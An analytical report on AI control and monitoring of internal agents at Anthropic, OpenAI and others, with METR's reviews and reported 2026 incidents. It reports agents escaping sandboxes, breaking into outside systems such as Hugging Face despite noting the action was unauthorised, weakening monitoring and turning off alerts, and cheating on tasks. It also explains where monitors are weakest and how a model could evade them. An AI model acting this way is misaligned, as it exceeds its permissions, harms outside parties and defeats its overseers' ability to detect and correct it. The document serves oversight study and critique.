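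Two weeks later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It gave no percentages, so it is unclear how much the lower rows of the table have changed. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic admitted that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but in general it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

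### Review during the work or after it

The monitors in the table all work offline, reading the record after the agent has acted, so they cannot stop the action. Anthropic knew of this limitation early on. The pilot report estimated that simple monitoring across most internal use, with the power to interrupt a model in rare cases, could reduce the risks it considered by more than a factor of ten.

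By August 2026, Anthropic was running its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or behind classifiers (automated filters that can block an action). Another model reviewed changes to infrastructure code before they merged. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects a capable model could get around the classifiers when it mattered, so the company treats them as one of several safeguards.

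In 2025, people reviewed code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, and a Claude model also checked proposed changes to some parts of them as a pilot. According to the August report, the automated reviewer runs on Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most internal code reviews, which would make the automated reviewer the only reviewer for many changes. Anthropic's figures on how much code Claude writes make his inference plausible.

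After the incidents of July and August, Anthropic added a real-time monitor for its evaluations rather than everyday work. The monitor checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a similar classifier to its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and receives a score. It modified this classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading detection.

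This extends monitoring to a stage that the deployment safeguards in Google DeepMind's framework do not cover. Anthropic had paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built the classifier, and at the end of August some still needed manual review or an updated version.

Anthropic now also reviews a model before staff use it widely. With Model 2, it started with a limited rollout in parts of the company that had better controls. According to Mowshowitz, the internal review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He would prefer the main review to happen at this point, because internal use may pose the greatest danger. But some of the best evidence about a model comes from using it, so a cautious first rollout with heavy monitoring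 may be better than a longer discussion without one.

### Who reviews the agents, and what people see

In 2025, Opus 4 sometimes monitored other copies of Opus 4. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model would deliberately ignore clear cases of bad behaviour, but its direct tests of this were small and often involved unusual tools and cartoonish misconduct. Anthropic based most of its confidence on other evidence about the model's goals. This was untrusted monitoring, and Anthropic relied on a general argument about alignment instead of specific safeguards against collusion.

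The August monitors are weaker than the strongest agents they watch. Mythos 5 and Model 2 are both more capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic describes the step up from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, as larger than the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2. The February sabotage report also gives grounds for trusting Opus 4.6. It claims that the model very probably has no coherent dangerous goals and would be very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the company's assessment. But if an employee runs an agent on Opus 4.8, the second monitor is a copy of the agent. Anthropic's setup is therefore closer to trusted monitoring than it was in 2025, but it does not fully match the definition.

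The monitors look for severe violations of the user's wishes, deception, sabotage of a task, and attempts to weaken security or escape observation. They also flag anything that might contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code for a future model to exploit. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. Anthropic's AI control researchers read about 50 agent records a week and escalate the worrying ones.

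That works out to roughly 2,600 records a year, at a company where agents write most of the code. The number could be reasonable if the filter selects the right 50 for people to review. Mowshowitz reads the test results as showing that the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the genuine problems in two of the cases tested. He thinks this would be tolerable if the losses were random, since repeated misbehaviour would still surface. But if the filter always discards the same kind of problem, the researchers will never see it.

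Human reviewers can also mistake correct flags for false positives. Anthropic found that this had sometimes happened with the automated monitors that look for flaws in its training environments, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have as a result. That review process was separate from the weekly reading of agent records, but reviewers in either process may come to expect false alarms if most of the flags they see are false.

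In 2025, Anthropic relied more on its own staff noticing things. The pilot report described ordinary use by employees, who tend to be cautious with a new model and quick to report odd behaviour, as one of the main ways the company would detect attempted sabotage. Anthropic also said it would reconsider the report's conclusions if a model worked in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. This threshold was useful because it measured human attention directly, but keeping enough staff watching becomes harder as agents do more work without an operator.

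### How Anthropic's risk rating changed

In October 2025, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models very low but "not completely negligible", and in February 2026 it repeated nearly the same verdict. In April, it called the risk "very low, but higher" than for earlier models. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, the main incident occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, when Mythos 5 acted against real targets on the live internet.

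Anthropic says it raised its risk rating from "very low" as a precaution, and believes its formal argument probably still supports the lower rating. The rating therefore doesn't follow from the argument alone. Mowshowitz thinks the risk is at least low and is inclined to call it medium. He points out that the same report rates the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model as low, which should rule out "very low" overall. None of these labels has a strict definition, and in 2025 the pilot report said its team could not reach a consensus on a precise probability.

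The August argument relies partly on monitoring. In Mowshowitz's summary of one step, a model would have to think about serious sabotage a great deal to succeed even once, so the monitors would probably catch it at least once. He doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the lesser kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. His objection is strong, because even when a monitor catches a warning sign, its operators may not recognise what it means, especially if they have seen many similar cases that came to nothing. The August argument also depends on the model's thinking being visible in the text that the monitor reads.

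### Whether the chain of thought stays readable

The 2025 evidence on this point was encouraging. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, the model could not keep the hidden task out of its written reasoning. But the pilot report also said that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such training, although it had moved away from the practice in two newer models so that it could rely more on their reasoning.

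A model that earns a lower score for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave such plans out of its reasoning rather than stop making them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not directly train its models against its monitoring systems, but it disclosed in the August 2026 post that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of training runs to train on a model's chain of thought by accident. In April, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and added technical measures to make such accidents less likely.

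Models may also learn to write for an imagined reviewer. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks whose instructions mentioned no reviewer. The company traced the habit to environments that did mention one, and resumed training from a point before the model had learned it. When a model writes for an imagined reviewer, its text is weaker evidence of what drives its behaviour, even if it isn't hiding anything.

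OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, has become harder to monitor. This can make a monitor less effective even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. The company may be reviewing as many sessions as before with the same reviewer but catching fewer of the cases it cares about.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that about five months of monitoring, covering tens of millions of internal coding sessions, had produced around 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity. In October 2026, it announced that it was widening its coverage.

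Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for controlling its own agents, and the company says that parts of the plan are already in production. Those parts therefore count as measures reported to be in use, whereas the company's safety framework says only what such measures "may include".

Meta and xAI have safety frameworks, but neither appears to have published a comparable account of how it monitors its internal agents. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, which leaves it unclear who, if anyone, reads the agents' logs. Either company may monitor its agents without reporting it, but outsiders have no basis for assuming so.

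### What zero serious alerts can show

How reassuring it is to see no top-level alerts in tens of millions of sessions depends on how many serious cases the monitor catches. Let *p* be the true rate of serious cases per session, *n* the number of sessions reviewed, and *d* the fraction of serious cases that the monitor catches. Each session then produces a top-level alert with probability *pd*, so the chance of seeing no alerts is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*npd*) when serious cases are rare.

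That chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* × *d* is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/(*n* × *d*), the chance of an alert would have been at least 95%. So after zero alerts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious cases is about 3/(*n* × *d*).

The following values are illustrative assumptions, not OpenAI's figures. Here *n* is fixed at 20 million sessions, and only the monitor's catch rate varies.

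| Assumed catch rate *d* | Upper bound on the rate of serious cases | Serious cases this allows in 20 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 6 million | about 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 6,700 | 3,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero in every row. The limits in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 900 only because *d* differs, and *d* cannot be inferred from the alert count. The last column is 3/*d*. Reviewing ten times as many sessions would lower the maximum rate tenfold but would not change the maximum number of missed cases. For a harm that needs to happen only once, such as a hidden flaw in the code that trains the next model, the number of cases matters more than the rate.

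The catch rate also depends on what happens before and after the monitor reads a session. Anthropic's sampling rates illustrate this. Suppose a serious case consists of one action, the system samples 25% of such actions, the first monitor flags 90% of the serious cases it reads, the filter keeps 40% of those, and human readers recognise 90% of what reaches them. Multiplying these rates gives a catch rate of about 8%, so zero confirmed cases would be compatible with up to 37 real ones. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, with the other assumptions unchanged, that limit rises to around 4,600. Even with a flawless monitor and flawless readers, the limit at that rate would be 1,500, because the monitor would never read 99.8% of the actions.

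A company can estimate *d* by staging attacks and counting how many its monitors catch. But these tests cover only the kinds of attack that testers thought of. A model that wanted to avoid detection would choose the situations where the monitors are weakest, so it would be caught less often than the test average.

The formula also assumes that each serious case has an independent chance of being caught. But copies of one model may all misbehave in the same way, so a monitor that misses the first case will probably miss the rest. If the monitor never catches that behaviour, *d* is zero, and no number of sessions with no detected cases gives an upper bound on how often it happens.

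The 1,000 moderate alerts are better evidence than no alerts would have been, because they show that the monitor was running and could flag something. They do not show how well it would detect an agent trying to look innocent. OpenAI's wider coverage should help with sessions nobody was reading before, where *d* was zero.

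## What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk three times: the pilot report in October 2025, the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, and the August 2026 risk report in October 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low. The risk could be low because Anthropic's safeguards would stop a misaligned model, or only because its models could not yet do much harm. In the second case, the conclusion would go out of date quickly, because the models keep improving.

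### What METR could see and what companies could remove

METR reached similar verdicts across its reviews, but its access varied widely. It could question Anthropic for both *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. Three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the August report from the document alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR also studied four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and it had different terms of access again for its November work on research automation at Anthropic.

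| Review | What METR had to work with | What the companies could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, a review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, written and spoken answers | Review it before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement; Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact or veto; METR made one minor point vaguer |
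| Four companies, May 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | Redact or anonymise their own information, or leave silently; no right to approve the report |
| August risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact or veto; Anthropic did neither |
| Research automation, November 2026 | Private version of the risk report, internal data, staff interviews | Redact, though METR could disclose this; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

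A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because the public sees only the reviews that companies don't block. Letting companies leave the four-company study silently has a similar effect, since readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked where the work was heading. In March 2026, METR said it wanted to move away from general vetoes, but Anthropic still had one over the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

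METR found the redactions in Anthropic's first two reports reasonable. In the pilot report, only the redacted details on training compute and on the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were material to METR's assessment. The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report had no large influence on its conclusions. By November the redactions were much more serious. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers what is missing, which is better than a text that looks complete, but nobody outside can check the reasoning that relied on the missing evidence.

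### Weak models or strong safeguards

In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 mainly because the model's abilities were limited. It fully accepted only one of Anthropic's three supporting claims, that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work lasting more than tens of minutes. It mostly agreed with the other two, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on a misaligned thought without writing it out, especially if it had been trained not to write such thoughts down. METR still considered this unlikely to matter, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable.

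The safeguards also contributed, but METR could not establish how much. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR pointed out that this difficulty probably depended on the company's precautions, not only on the model's abilities, and that current models might conceivably manage such sabotage if there were no precautions.

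METR asked for evidence that the monitors were accurate, and Anthropic supplied some, but METR had not tested the monitors itself at that point. It had considered running them on its own collection of agent misbehaviour and decided against it because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were designed to detect. It recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on deliberately misaligned models or on real incidents that people had found.

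With Opus 4.6, it became harder to argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it objected that Anthropic had provided very limited evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR was unsure how much the follow-up had pressured them, and it did not think a survey like this would reliably catch a worrying new ability in any case.

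METR's other main objection concerned Anthropic's evidence that the model was aligned. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected its results. METR also listed clearly misaligned behaviour, some of which it had seen itself. Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one internal set of long software tasks. The misaligned behaviour was not a sign of a coherent plan, but it gave METR the impression that Anthropic's assessment could have missed similar behaviour. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from that assessment.

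METR did agree that the model's limits, together with Anthropic's security and monitoring, made ambitious harmful actions very difficult. That claim combines both kinds of reassurance, so its agreement cannot be divided neatly between them. But its advice suggests that it did not see the safeguards as finished:

- It wanted Anthropic to raise the coverage of its Claude Code monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%.
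- It recommended adversarial tests of the monitoring, of the review of code changes and of the scans that look for bad incentives in training environments.
- It recommended using several different models for important reviews, so that a blind spot in one model, or collusion between copies of it, would do less damage.

The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the pilot report, in which Anthropic said that monitoring covered a large majority of internal Claude Code use. The system may have covered most users but checked only a tenth of their activity, or coverage may have changed between the two reports. A coverage figure means little unless the company says what it is a share of.

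Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after seeing METR's draft review. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections, but kept its overall conclusion and its two main objections. It recommends reading its review of the first version of the report. I would follow that advice, because most of the revisions improved Anthropic's argument, which does not by itself help a monitor catch more.

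METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Six months later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during an evaluation in January 2026, before METR's review began. Anthropic found the case only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. This does not refute METR's point about public use, but a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has searched for them carefully. In 2025 METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

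METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's August 2026 report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Such agreement can rest on more than safeguards, because Anthropic still argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, and only then turns to safeguards.

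Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so for a model that is misaligned throughout without anyone knowing, which is the case AI control is meant to address. Anthropic's low risk rating for that case therefore has to rely on the claims that such a model is very unlikely to exist and would probably lack the skill to act covertly. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their review as relatively lightweight, worked from the report alone and so could not test the safeguards.

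In May 2026, METR judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's agreement with Anthropic on sabotage was therefore not a formality, though it provides less evidence about AI control than the word "low" suggests.

### Four companies, one month

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gathered its own evidence about whole companies instead of commenting on a developer's argument about a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would survive attempts to find it or shut it down.

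METR split the question into means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue deployment needs if anyone is looking for it.

The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks rules to complete its assignment is troublesome and sometimes dangerous, but it has no obvious reason to keep a secret operation running after the assignment ends.

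On opportunity, METR concluded that reading the chain of thought was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. METR based this partly on technical information about how the models are built and partly on tests of how they performed without written reasoning. It also relied on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but these statements do not rule out accidents like the ones Anthropic disclosed in August. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Outside tests in 2026 revealed gaps in monitoring coverage.

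METR concluded from these findings that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, such as a few unauthorised copies of an agent, but not the means to make them highly robust. An agent could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Both of those limits depend on the company having already noticed something. A company needs a reason to start an active investigation, and a monitor is one of the few things that could provide it. The conclusion is more reassuring for a company with good monitoring than for one without it, and the public report does not help readers tell which companies have it. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly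 relevant to the main assessment. It also admits that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. xAI did not take part, but Meta did, so METR has learned something about how Meta monitors its agents, which Meta has not described publicly in any detail.

The finding about small rogue deployments describes the agents of February and March. Several companies have trained stronger agents since, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The November assessment of Anthropic covers one company and measures how fast research is accelerating, so it is not the planned repeat.

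### What a reviewer needs from a developer

Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on safety cases that the company writes and judges itself. In one that it made public, the company argued that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden aims. Outside researchers published a review of that safety case in April 2026 and raised substantive new concerns that affected what it covered and how far anyone could use it to make decisions. They explained that a company might miss such problems because, as in other fields, people who write the case for their own product are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives.

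That review started from a published argument, and some of its recommendations cover what information developers should give reviewers. METR's work with Anthropic is a good example of this in practice.

Reviewers first need claims specific enough to be proven false. In 2025, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, which was hard to assess because the company did not say how complex. METR suggested stating the length of task that the model could not complete while hiding its reasoning. It also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed its conclusion had the results been different. Without that, a reviewer can find faults but not know whether they matter.

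The reviewer also needs a way to check what the company says. For the pilot report, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that the model had not been seen deliberately underperforming in evaluations. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic allowed it to contact staff privately. By publication METR had managed only one such interview, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also used Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models when judging whether the argument extended to Opus 4.1, but it could not directly verify those estimates.

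In one answer on the list, Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This could have happened without dishonesty, because the company had not looked closely enough before METR asked. The answer affected how far anyone could trust the monitors that read the chain of thought.

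Reviewers also benefit from hearing about experiments that went wrong. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The report alone would have given METR no reason to change its view on either point.

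These are reasons to give reviewers the underlying records as well as the finished report. The report contains the evidence its writers thought important, and part of a reviewer's job is to find what they overlooked.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every leading AI company to give a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee (quoted in full in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving this access regardless of what other companies did. By mid-October, METR had employee-level access.

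Embedding an evaluator in the company could solve several of the problems in the earlier reviews. The evaluator can ask follow-up questions in person, read records that nobody selected for them, and notice when a safeguard described in a report is no longer running. The January incident suggests that outside scrutiny can help even before evaluators start reading, because the company has to assemble its records first.

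METR runs on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so under its usual arrangement donors would fund the embedded staff, which makes payment less of a concern. But METR could hardly do its work without the model access that companies give it, so a company that threatened to withdraw that access would have considerable leverage.

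Control over publication matters more, particularly for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. In the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish described METR's November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators, so its terms may not carry over to them. Those terms are still a reasonable minimum. Under them, METR could say that Anthropic had cut something and whether the cut affected its findings. An embedded team should also be free to announce that a company has restricted or ended its access. Otherwise, the problem of silent exit from the four-company study would recur in another form.

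Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. On independence, he cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

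METR's record only partly supports him. It has said publicly that Anthropic's risk report understated the pace of research, which a captured reviewer would not do. But it has also admitted to softening its approach to protect relationships. Close ties are therefore most likely to affect smaller judgements that outsiders have very little chance of noticing, such as which redaction to contest or which awkward detail to leave out.

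A harder objection to answer is that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. The law gives a supervisor access that the bank can't cancel after an unwelcome finding, whereas METR relies on a promise from the company it is examining. That promise has some force because ending the arrangement would bring bad publicity, but an evaluator still can't make Anthropic fix a monitor or stop using a model. Audits required by law could provide some of this authority.

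In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said large banks get teams of resident examiners, and he expected METR's six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted in the article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

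Krell is right if the six try to read everything. They would do better to choose a few measurements that Anthropic has an interest in getting wrong. They could draw their own random samples of agent activity to see how much of it the monitors had read, and design staged attacks without telling the monitoring team in advance. Six people could manage that, and the results would show how much the monitors cover and how much they catch, which Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish.

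## What the incidents of 2026 showed about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought for signs of misalignment, and it used them on many of its large training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding work. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The outside investigators did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account, but a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own monitoring.

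OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards because filters that block dangerous actions would have hidden what the models could do. That is a good reason to turn off the filters, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor, which can read an agent's reasoning and alert a person without affecting the result.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's ordinary security tools were still running, and its staff noticed some odd behaviour. OpenAI's August technical report describes four occasions when someone could have stopped the agents.

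| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
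| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service that agents had taken over | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

None of these alerts concerned the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July came from separate activity against OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered its own part in it from Hugging Face credentials that its staff had found among files the agents had stored.

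The June warning, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes, is the most troubling. Responders had found the message board by then, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know it existed. They repaired the service and let testing resume.

A misalignment monitor might have made the danger clearer, because it reads an agent's written reasoning as well as its network traffic. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then carried on. A few others refused to take part.

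The response on 19 July was also slow. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, and in that time agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It also introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity after any of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was real, but staff had judged it tolerable. Under the new rule, a severe alert like that one would lead to a pause.

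The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring on this scale uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) being monitored. The company did not say what share of its total compute that covers. With overhead this high, researchers will always have some reason to ask for exemptions.

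In November, OpenAI added a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that the system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and will stop all output if the system fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system to end a job. The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. In June, the on-call staff decided not to stop the job, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

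### Why the replay is weaker evidence

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In October, it described replaying the recorded activity with its expanded monitors running. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

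The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that staff could have interrupted the agents "well before our models were able to access external services". This is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline, in which agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thirty hours earlier, late in the evening of 9 July, agents had already reached a public website and run code inside a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. If the alert came around then, it would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face but too late for the Modal customer.

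The replay shows that the agents' behaviour was visible to a monitor, but OpenAI knew what the monitor was supposed to find. For its reviews of past training runs, the company had used lessons from the investigation to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour involved in the breach. If the monitors in the replay had the same improvements, OpenAI was testing them on the case they had been adjusted to catch.

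A replay also leaves out what happens after the alert. The recorded agents could not react to being watched, and no one had to decide at night whether to halt an important test. OpenAI assumes its staff would have acted, but they received real alerts in June and July, and the tests continued. A single recording also cannot show how often the monitor raises false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every session would have passed the replay, even though staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

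Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published. The outside investigation by Redwood Research and METR in August did not provide that validation. Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the work.

OpenAI had used replays before, as *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. The company paused internal use of a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the problem cases with a new monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Here too, the company was evaluating its own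 work, but it did report that the safeguards missed some actions.

### The September detection

The best evidence for monitoring comes from September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. The company then paused its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days to strengthen its safeguards, and resumed on 1 October.

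In July, by comparison, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came 11 days after they regained internet access. The September case is also stronger evidence than the replay, because the monitor had to detect something nobody had flagged beforehand and a person had to respond.

This is still only one case, and OpenAI supplied the figures. The company had been looking specifically for unauthorised internet access since July, so the monitor may do worse with unfamiliar behaviour. The three minutes measure how soon someone started reading, not how soon the model stopped. Outsiders also can't estimate the monitor's reliability without knowing how many similar events it missed.

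### Anthropic's unwatched evaluations

Anthropic's incidents also happened in evaluations, and they took much longer to find. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The January case involving Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months.

At the time, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and a sample can easily miss the one run in which a model attacks a real company.

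The real-time monitor that Anthropic announced in August ends the task without waiting for a person when it detects an escape attempt. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff make that decision, although the company says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Anthropic's approach seems better for evaluations, because a false alarm wastes one test run, while an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

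### Weakened monitoring and safety cases

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring system while doing ordinary coding tasks. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company had no "satisfying explanation" yet and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

In response, OpenAI planned to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload. This would be a sensible change, because staff would have to explain before the work began why the monitoring was good enough. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to ExploitGym, someone would have had to record that the misalignment monitors were off.

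The plan appears to be partly in force. According to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI said in November that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. But such a safety case could rely mainly on isolation and include little about monitoring. The October disclosure also concerned internal coding, which may not count as a research workload. A monitoring safety case for every category of work is therefore still best treated as a plan.

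### Coverage or reliability

These incidents support two readings. The more hopeful one is that monitoring works where companies run it, so the main failure was incomplete coverage. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off during the July breach, which went on for days. In September the monitors were on, and a person was looking at the problem within 20 minutes. Anthropic's incidents fit this pattern, as does the unmonitored agent that deleted many jobs.

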